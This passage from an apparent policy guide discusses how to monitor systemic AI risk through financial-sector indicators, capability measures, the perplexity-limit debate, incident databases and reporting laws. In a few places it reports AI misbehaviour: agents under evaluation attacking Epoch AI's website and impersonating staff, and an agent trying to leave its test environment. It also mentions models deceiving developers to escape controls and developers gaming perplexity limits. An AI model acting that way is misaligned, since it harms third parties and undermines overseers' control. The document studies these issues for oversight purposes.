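The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, contains probably the fullest public list of AI indicators for any one sector. The report separates direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which measure something that tends to accompany the weakness. For example, the number of critical services that rely on one AI supplier is a direct indicator, while the number of AI-related job advertisements is a proxy.

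The FSB suggests measuring dependence on suppliers by counting the AI applications that come from outside firms, listing the critical ones, and estimating how long a bank would need to switch supplier. To account for firm size, it also suggests measuring the share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI. To assess whether banks might all act alike, it proposes counting how many use each widely available model or training dataset.

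Few authorities collect much of this. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, most from supervisors. A large majority gathered data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Only a few collected anything on whether AI was making markets move together. The authorities' surveys generally left out AI suppliers, and they mostly relied on banks' own judgment of which services were critical. Even simple counts may not be comparable, because when banks buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a third party's model and others as their own.

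Some of the best figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that third parties had implemented 33 percent of AI uses in financial services in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. Firms rated about 16 percent of these third-party uses as highly material to their business. That means only about 5 percent of all AI uses (16 percent of 33 percent) were both third-party and highly material, which is much less alarming than the 33 percent.

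The three model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44 percent of all those named, up from 18 percent two years earlier. These figures aren't enough to calculate an HHI. Assuming the rest of the market consisted of tiny providers, the HHI would be about 650 if the three had equal shares. It could be about 1,900, above the American threshold for high concentration, if one had nearly all of the 44 percent. The figures also measure how often firms name a provider, not its market share, so a provider counts equally whether a bank uses it for one chatbot or for all of its lending.

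Proxies are cheaper, and some are updated much more often. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, although its coverage of the largest financial firms is uneven. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used patent applications to follow the spread of AI in algorithmic trading. The FSB also looked at patent applications from the largest American banks and found that the share involving AI had levelled off over three years. In 2025, however, the Census survey showed a sharp rise in lenders' use of AI. Both results can be right, because a bank that buys AI from a supplier has nothing to patent, but anyone who had looked only at patents would have concluded that adoption was slowing.

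The largest gap is in measuring how AI systems react to one another in a market. The FSB wrote in 2025 that no direct indicators of this were available, either from measuring interactions between models or from stress tests. Outages can provide indirect evidence. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when a chatbot goes down, some traders must have been relying on it, even if their firms don't report this in surveys.

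In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England planned to combine its survey with intelligence from markets and supervisors and the views of the AI Consortium. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, saying it was running scenario analyses and simulations, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). This work could begin to fill the gap that the FSB described, if the simulated agents behave like the ones firms use.

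The European Systemic Risk Board has worked more on the causes of systemic risk from AI than on data about it. Its *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) announced a study of which features of AI could create or amplify systemic risk in finance, and how. The study helps a multi-stakeholder body decide what to measure, but someone still has to collect the data.

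### When employment figures disagree

Even good indicators can appear to contradict each other. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

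Both findings could be right, because the Stanford figure covers the youngest workers while the Danish one is an average over all ages. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 5 percent of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 19 percent, total employment falls by 0.95 percent. The Danish study also mainly followed people who already had jobs. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates, the earnings and hours of their existing staff may not change.

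The Stanford figure is also a gap between two groups, not a fall in one. If employment in the exposed jobs drops from 100 to 93 while the peer group's rises from 100 to 115, the gap is 19 percent, although the exposed group has lost only 7 percent. Exposure also differs from use. Researchers usually judge exposure by whether AI could do a job's tasks, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used chatbots. Their surveys were from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, and Danish employers may react differently from American ones.

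To reconcile the studies, researchers could make the same calculation in both countries. They could use Danish records up to 2026 to follow new hires aged 22 to 25 by occupation, and divide American employers into those that adopted AI early and those that didn't. If the gap appears mainly at the early adopters, AI is a likely cause. If it is equally large at firms that hardly use AI, something else probably explains most of it, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring after the pandemic.

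A monitoring body should report both figures with their labels rather than average them, because they bear on different risks. An average over all workers is a reasonable indicator of whether AI is reducing household incomes now. Hiring of young people is a leading indicator of a slower risk. A profession that trains few beginners today will be short of experienced people in ten years, when it may need them to check or replace AI.

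### Measuring what models can do

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, quickly stop being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9 percent when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. When scores are this close to the maximum, the test can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

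Time horizons avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, records how long skilled people take on each task and has AI agents try the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agents' success rates to find the task length at which they succeed half the time. The UN panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that the best systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, an 8-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours at the slower rate and 512 hours at the faster one.

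The 50 percent level is easy to misread. Suppose an agent's odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task, and its 50 percent horizon is 4 hours. It would then succeed 80 percent of the time on 1-hour tasks, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. A hospital would care about the 99 percent horizon, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may be content with the 50 percent horizon.

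Critics also doubt that the measure isolates task length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* notes that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones require specialist knowledge and harder reasoning. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect better knowledge of machine learning. The measurements are also becoming harder to make, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of their METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

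Composite measures combine many benchmarks in one score. The research organisation Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that, in its basic form, sets

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. As the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to compare models that have not taken all the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough. Old benchmarks can drop out as they wear out without breaking the series.

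Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it covered as over the two before, and that METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024. The two measures are built very differently, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the speed-up is real. But a composite score can't show which ability improved, so a body monitoring AI in hospitals might find that most of the gain was in mathematics.

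Hacker and colleagues' objection to the AI Act, that less advanced models can be dangerous too, also applies to capability indicators. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research arm, recommends combining general capability with tests for particular harms and a measure of reach. To limit the cost, developers would run the most demanding tests only on models that exceed a capability threshold or that people will use in high-risk fields. But the threshold brings back some of the dependence on general capability that the extra tests are meant to reduce.

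### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a simpler measure. Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

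Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures as a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

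Loss is useful as an indicator because developers can measure it before they finish training a model, and it has continued to improve while benchmarks have saturated. It also reflects better training methods, unlike the count of computing operations used for the AI Act's threshold.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but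 scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, but evidence from OpenAI's models supports the point. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

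Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

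Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept many of these problems but would still welcome the limit as a start, with an independent party to judge compliance. They think an outside organisation could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts, which would help to compare models from different companies. Such comparisons are unreliable because companies use different data and their models divide text into tokens differently. For a monitoring body, loss is most useful as an early sign that one developer's next models will be stronger. It is a poor measure of danger, because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do and in how many people rely on them.

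### Thresholds, gaming and missing data

A body that follows many indicators will see some of them jump by chance. Suppose it watches 20 and sets each threshold so that random variation crosses it in 5 percent of months. The chance of at least one false signal in a given month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the body waits until an indicator has crossed its threshold two months in a row, the chance falls to about 5 percent, assuming that the indicators and the months are independent. Waiting delays the signal by a month, which may be acceptable for hiring figures but not for a triage tool that has started to miss heart attacks.

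A threshold can be based on how much disruption people can withstand, as well as on past variation. If hospitals can manage without their triage tool for eight hours, the threshold for outages should be well below eight hours, even if long outages have become normal. The body should set the threshold before it sees the data, because it is tempting to move a threshold that an indicator has just crossed. It should also set a date for reviewing the threshold.

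Once a threshold has consequences for companies, some will try to satisfy the measure without reducing the risk. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for perplexity, in which a developer trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. A developer could also do this more subtly. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 is changed to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1 percent of the test text. Each of these tokens has a loss of 13.8, so the average rises to 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.89. That is close to GPT-4's figure, although the model is still as good at mathematics as it was before.

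An auditor who read the training code would probably find this trick. Cases are harder when a developer changes its training method for a legitimate reason and the loss happens to rise. It helps to keep some test questions secret and to use several measures that a company can't easily manipulate together. A body can also keep some indicators only for its own information, with no penalty attached, so that nobody gains by distorting them.

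Missing data is harder to handle because it is rarely missing at random. A bank that can't say which models its suppliers use may be more exposed than one that can. The FSB warns that voluntary surveys suffer from selection bias and recommends cutting them to a few valuable questions. One authority credited its very high response rate to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly.

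Some data exists but stays inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR examined the first of these with unusually good access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. A body that publishes indicators should therefore mark such figures as "withheld", since only the company or someone with power over it can release them, and keep "unknown" for figures that nobody has measured and that more research may fill in.

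## Collecting incident reports and finding patterns in them

Incident reports can alert a body to failures that nobody was measuring, because indicators cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. The reports help only if someone notices the failure, decides to report it, and includes enough detail for an analyst to connect it with similar ones.

### Incidents and hazards

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident.

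The OECD defines an AI incident as serious if it causes a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment. Its gravest category, an AI disaster, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. This is the OECD term closest to a systemic failure.

The *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026) describes a February case in which a sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, prompted treatment with intravenous fluids that might have been wrong for a dialysis patient. A clinician intervened, so in the OECD's terms this was a hazard. It would have been an incident if the patient had fallen ill, and a serious incident if the patient had died. The software's fault would have been the same in all three cases, so a body looking for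 shared failures needs reports of hazards as much as reports of incidents.

Perset and Aranda also allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one, which is why their definition includes a "series of events". Other definitions are narrower. In December 2025 the non-profit The Future Society brought together 36 experts from government, industry, research and civil society, and its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes disagreements over whether near misses, deliberate misuse and gradual effects such as job losses should count.

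### Noticing a failure and deciding to report it

Most known AI incidents come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society. Dramatic events are therefore more likely to become known than routine errors. A nurse who corrects a wrong triage rating from AI software probably won't contact a journalist, and may not even tell the supplier.

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts reports from anyone. Its founder hoped companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but eight years later few do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he blames legal liability. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, the victim's lawyers may obtain it and use it in court. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and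 roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting on the result.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn those incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it wouldn't help a hospital that bought a similar product from someone else. Some developers also publish incidents voluntarily, though they choose which ones. Confidentiality clauses in contracts also typically stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data.

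### What a report should contain

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions of a reporting system, including its policy goal. The goal affects what the form should cover, such as how badly one person suffered if a court is awarding compensation, or what else uses the same model if a body is looking for systemic risk.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard form. Its starting point was 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AIID and a database of product recalls. The form keeps ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and adds 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity, and the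 type of harm.

The short compulsory list makes reporting easier, but it leaves out most of what an analyst needs to trace a shared failure. The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, how widely people use it, and whether several AI systems interacted are all optional. Someone who answers every question might still name only the product a hospital bought, not the model it runs on. Perset and colleagues say that other organisations may make more questions compulsory. A body that monitors systemic risk should require the date, the product version and the underlying model, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

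Even a report written by experts may not identify the AI models involved or their developers. In October 2026, AI agents that a safety-testing company was evaluating tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers in its account, listed as incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, because it had not verified which were involved. Leaving out the names was fair to the developers, but readers can't tell whether the same models have done this elsewhere.

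### Sorting and merging reports

Human editors review each submission to the AIID. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models instead, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If the models label two of the three articles about an incident as describing a hazard, the monitor records the event as a hazard.

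People also disagree about how to label incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by cause, severity and type of risk. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers revised their instructions, the best model agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. A body that compares severity across years should have two people rate a sample of reports each year and publish how often they agree.

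Merging reports correctly is difficult. Analysts should merge articles that describe the same incident, such as ten articles about one hospital's faulty tool. If the same fault causes incidents at ten hospitals, they should keep ten entries and link them, because merging them would hide how far the fault had spread. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. An incident that leads to a death in January, a lawsuit in June and a verdict the following year could therefore appear as three incidents.

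### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep quiet, but they cover far fewer events than the databases do. The table gives the reporting rules in the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Code of Practice of July 2025, California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act with the changes agreed when the governor signed it that December. Lawmakers can change deadlines, so a company with an incident to report should check the current text.

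| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems (December 2027 at the earliest) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the developer learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | The national authority that supervises product safety | No duty to publish |
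| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights | The Act says "without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
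| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
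| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One patient's death involving a triage tool would fall far below that threshold. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the tool's developer would have ten days to report the death. If the underlying model is among those with systemic risk, the company that trained it may also have to report the death under the Code, but only once it learns that the model was involved.

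The laws are weakest where many small harms share a cause. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 and the AI Act and found that neither has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If a faulty update delayed treatment for five patients in each of 40 hospitals without seriously harming any of them, it would affect 200 people and nobody would have to report it. Gomez and colleagues also found that neither law requires anyone to report near misses or provides a way to treat an incident as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible. SB 53 does cover one kind of warning sign, because its category for deceptive models requires no injury.

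Reports under these laws go to separate authorities in Europe and the United States, none of which has to publish individual cases. The AI Office can demand more documents from a developer after a report, but an outside body sees only what the authorities agree to share. The outside body should ask for a few details of each incident, such as the month, sector, model and type of fault. Those details would often be enough to show that two authorities were looking at the same problem.

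A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because companies already cooperate on software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. The politics probably are easier, but reporting of failures that involve no attack, such as a triage tool misjudging heart attacks, would have to wait.

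### Why the counts mislead

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues, a rise of 55 percent. This rise in recorded incidents doesn't establish that AI became 55 percent more harmful.

The patterns in incident reports depend partly on where the editors look. Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July describes 148 new entries. Of the 25 that concern political influence, 14 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. This search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but Kosovo's share of the entries doesn't measure its share of the world's political deepfakes. New entries can also describe old events, such as one of the 148 that concerns Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in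 February 2023. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the totals for past years keep changing for this reason.

The counts also lack a denominator. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a US government workshop, proposed measuring harm against exposure, as road safety experts do with miles travelled. Suppose robotaxis have 20 crashes over 2 million miles one year and 40 over 8 million the next. Crashes have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 10 to 5 per million miles. For a triage tool, the denominator would be the number of patients it sorted. Often only the developer of a general-purpose chatbot knows how much people use it.

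The OECD has tried measuring AI incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. Its monitor listed about 19,500 of them in early December 2026, and the OECD notes there that the share has fallen. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the data, found it stable. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower this share even if the number of incidents and hazards stayed the same.

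Finally, changes in method can make counts harder to compare over time. The OECD switched to language models for classification in November 2024, and Schwab and colleagues note a sharper rise in its figures from January 2025. Some of that rise may come from the new method, although the OECD is relabelling older entries to make them comparable. The OECD also defines hazards so broadly that forecasts can count. One of its newest entries in December 2026 was a news story about warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices.

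The databases are still useful. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a body can then ask who else uses the same product. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes are getting more or less coverage, which is a sensible way to use news data.

The AIID's funding is also a weakness. In *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder says it runs on a tight budget and hopes to rely on sponsors from the compliance industry, who would have direct input into its development. A public body that depends on the AIID has good reason to help pay for it.

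### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can give a rough idea of how many incidents the databases have missed.

Suppose one database holds 200 incidents from a given year, another holds 150, and 30 appear in both. Of the second database's 150 incidents, 30, or 20 percent, are also in the first. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first has found about 20 percent of the total, so the total is

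200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

Together the databases contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, which leaves about 680 that are in neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 700 to 1,300 for the total number of incidents.

The formula assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This is clearly false for databases that draw on the same news, since a front-page story will probably reach both. If there were 2,000 incidents, independent databases would share only about 15. Common sources could double that to 30, and the formula would then give a total of only 1,000. The formula also misses incidents that journalists could never hear about, because they have no chance of appearing in either database. For both reasons, the true total is probably higher than 1,000.

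Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the databases share 40 incidents but analysts recognise only 30 of them, the correct estimate is 750. Both databases must also use the same definition, so the analyst has to remove hazards from the OECD's list before comparing it with a list of harms. The MIT tracker can't serve as a second source alongside the AIID, because all its incidents come from the AIID. The overlap would be complete, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

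Hospital complaints or insurance claims, for example, would make a better second source because they don't depend on journalists. If 150 incidents from hospital complaints included only 5 of the 200 from the news, the estimate would rise to 6,000.

### Finding a shared cause

In different quarters of 2026, the AIID added two entries about patients who allegedly had strokes after AI-assisted navigation systems gave surgeons faulty guidance during sinus operations, one in 2022 and one in 2023. Two alleged cases may be a coincidence, but an analyst who saw both would want to know whether the surgeons used the same product and version. The analyst would also need the number of operations, because two strokes in 500 would be far more worrying than two in 500,000.

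With more reports, a body can check whether one model is involved in more incidents than its share of use would predict. Suppose hospitals report 12 missed heart attacks in three months, and Model M was behind nine of them, although it sorts only 40 percent of patients. If M were no worse than the others, it would be behind about five, and the chance of nine or more would be 1.5 percent. This is weaker evidence against M if the analyst also checked many other combinations of model and fault. Among 30 independent combinations, the chance that at least one looks this suspicious is about 37 percent, even if no model is worse than the others.

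The cluster is a good reason to investigate Model M but not enough to condemn it, because hospitals that use M may also be better at reporting. The body can run its fixed test cases on M and competing models, since those results don't depend on who sends in reports. It can also set a rule in advance, such as investigating whenever three organisations report the same fault in the same model within 30 days, however minor each case is.

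If the tests confirm the fault, the body should publish a short warning listing the product, the version, the kind of mistake and what hospitals should check. The warning can leave out the names of the hospitals that reported the fault. The body can publish the full analysis later, including the number of patients exposed and how it counted them.

### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

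The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took it over. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of anything that seemed unsafe. Experienced aviation staff read the reports, phone the reporter if something is unclear, and then remove identifying details. If a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

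To encourage reporting, the FAA also generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The programme is meant to warn other airlines about a hazard before they encounter it. It is not designed to measure how common each problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

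Because copies of an AI model are identical, hospitals using the same model may learn even more from each other's near misses than flight crews learn from each other's mistakes. But AI lacks most of the conditions that make NASA's programme work. McGregor singles out the blameless culture, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. No neutral organisation plays NASA's part across the AI industry, and no regulator offers AI companies or their staff a comparable exemption from penalties. Such an exemption also couldn't stop injured people from suing.

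Aviation also differs from AI in two ways that no law can change. Pilots share a professional training and know what a normal flight looks like, whereas a clerk who uses a chatbot may not notice a wrong answer. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because they are on the plane. In addition, the FAA can order every airline to change a part or a procedure, while few bodies that monitor AI can order anything.

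A single sector could still copy much of the programme. A university could collect confidential reports from hospital staff, and the health regulator could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It also calls for an exemption from competition law so that competing companies can share safety information. A voluntary system shouldn't replace the compulsory one, because companies are most tempted to hide the worst incidents.

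### Harms that never become incidents

Slow harms are hard to record as incidents because they may have no date, place or victim. Only 5 of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July concern economic, employment, pricing or profiling harms, and each is about a specific allegation, such as a claim that a hiring tool secretly scored applicants. The 19 percent employment gap that Stanford economists found among young workers could not be an entry, because no single event caused it and no graduate can tell whether AI is the reason they don't have a job.

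Some harms go unnoticed even by the people who suffer them. Suppose 10,000 people from a minority apply for jobs, and biased software cuts their chance of an interview from 25 to 20 percent. As a result, 500 people lose an interview. But 8,000 applicants are rejected in all, and 7,500 of them would have been rejected anyway, so the chance that any one of them was rejected because of the bias is only 1 in 16. Few would complain, and those who did would have no proof that the software had treated them unfairly.

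A body has to measure these harms directly, because better reporting forms won't solve this problem. To test hiring software, it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It can track lost skills with the drills described earlier, in which a hospital works without AI for a day. It can follow employment through official statistics that record which firms use AI, and measure trust in courts or news by repeating the same survey every year, though it will still struggle to separate AI's effect on trust from other causes.

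The Future Society suggests adding standard AI codes to existing public health reporting, which covers whole populations. If every record of a heart attack noted whether an AI tool had triaged the patient, researchers could compare death rates with and without the tool, even if no doctor had suspected a fault. They would have to allow for differences between the patients, since hospitals might use the tool mainly for milder cases.

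The body should mark the risks on its shortlist that could never lead to an incident report. For these risks, a lack of reports is not evidence of safety, so someone has to be responsible for collecting other evidence.

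## Getting from developers what only they can see

Developers hold much of the evidence that a monitoring body can't collect. They have records of how people use their models, and they know what those models did in tests that nobody outside the company saw. European law now requires the largest developers to document some of this for the AI Office, and a few companies publish parts of it. A multi-stakeholder body can't demand the rest, so it needs to ask for specific things in a form a company might agree to.

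### What a developer can and cannot see

Suppose several hospitals notice that a triage tool built on Model M has become worse at spotting heart attacks. The developer can check whether it changed the model that week and how many other customers received the change. Outsiders could take months to work this out.

Developers usually have four kinds of information that others lack:

- Use at scale: how many people and companies use each version, and for what kinds of task.
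- Attempts at misuse: for example, accounts that repeatedly ask for help with break-ins, including attempts that the safeguards stopped.
- Unreleased models: in an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company for coding and generating data, while only certain customers outside it had access.
- Internal near misses: for example, an agent that tries to leave its test environment before an engineer stops it.

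A developer sees much less of what happens after a model gives its answer. A discharge letter written by its model can look sensible to the developer but be wrong for the patient. If the hospital's software passes the letter to a rival company's model, neither developer sees the whole chain. A developer that sells through software vendors may not know which hospitals use its model. One that publishes its model's weights can't see what people do with the copies.

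Under the Code of Practice, signatories have to document how their model fits into other systems only as far as they know, and they have to look for serious incidents in news stories, police reports and incident databases. A monitoring body that collects evidence from hospitals or banks can therefore offer developers useful information in exchange for theirs.

### The process under the Code of Practice

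The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the full text of the Code's safety chapter. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and who is responsible. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company then works through these steps for each model, completing the first four before release:

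1. Identify the risks. The company lists risks that could be systemic, including the four that the Code specifies, and describes how each could happen.
2. Analyse them. It tests the model, gathers other evidence such as expert interviews, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. Decide what is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin.
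4. Reduce the risks. If they are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market, and then assesses it again.
5. Report to the AI Office. The report gives the company's reasons for going ahead and its test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
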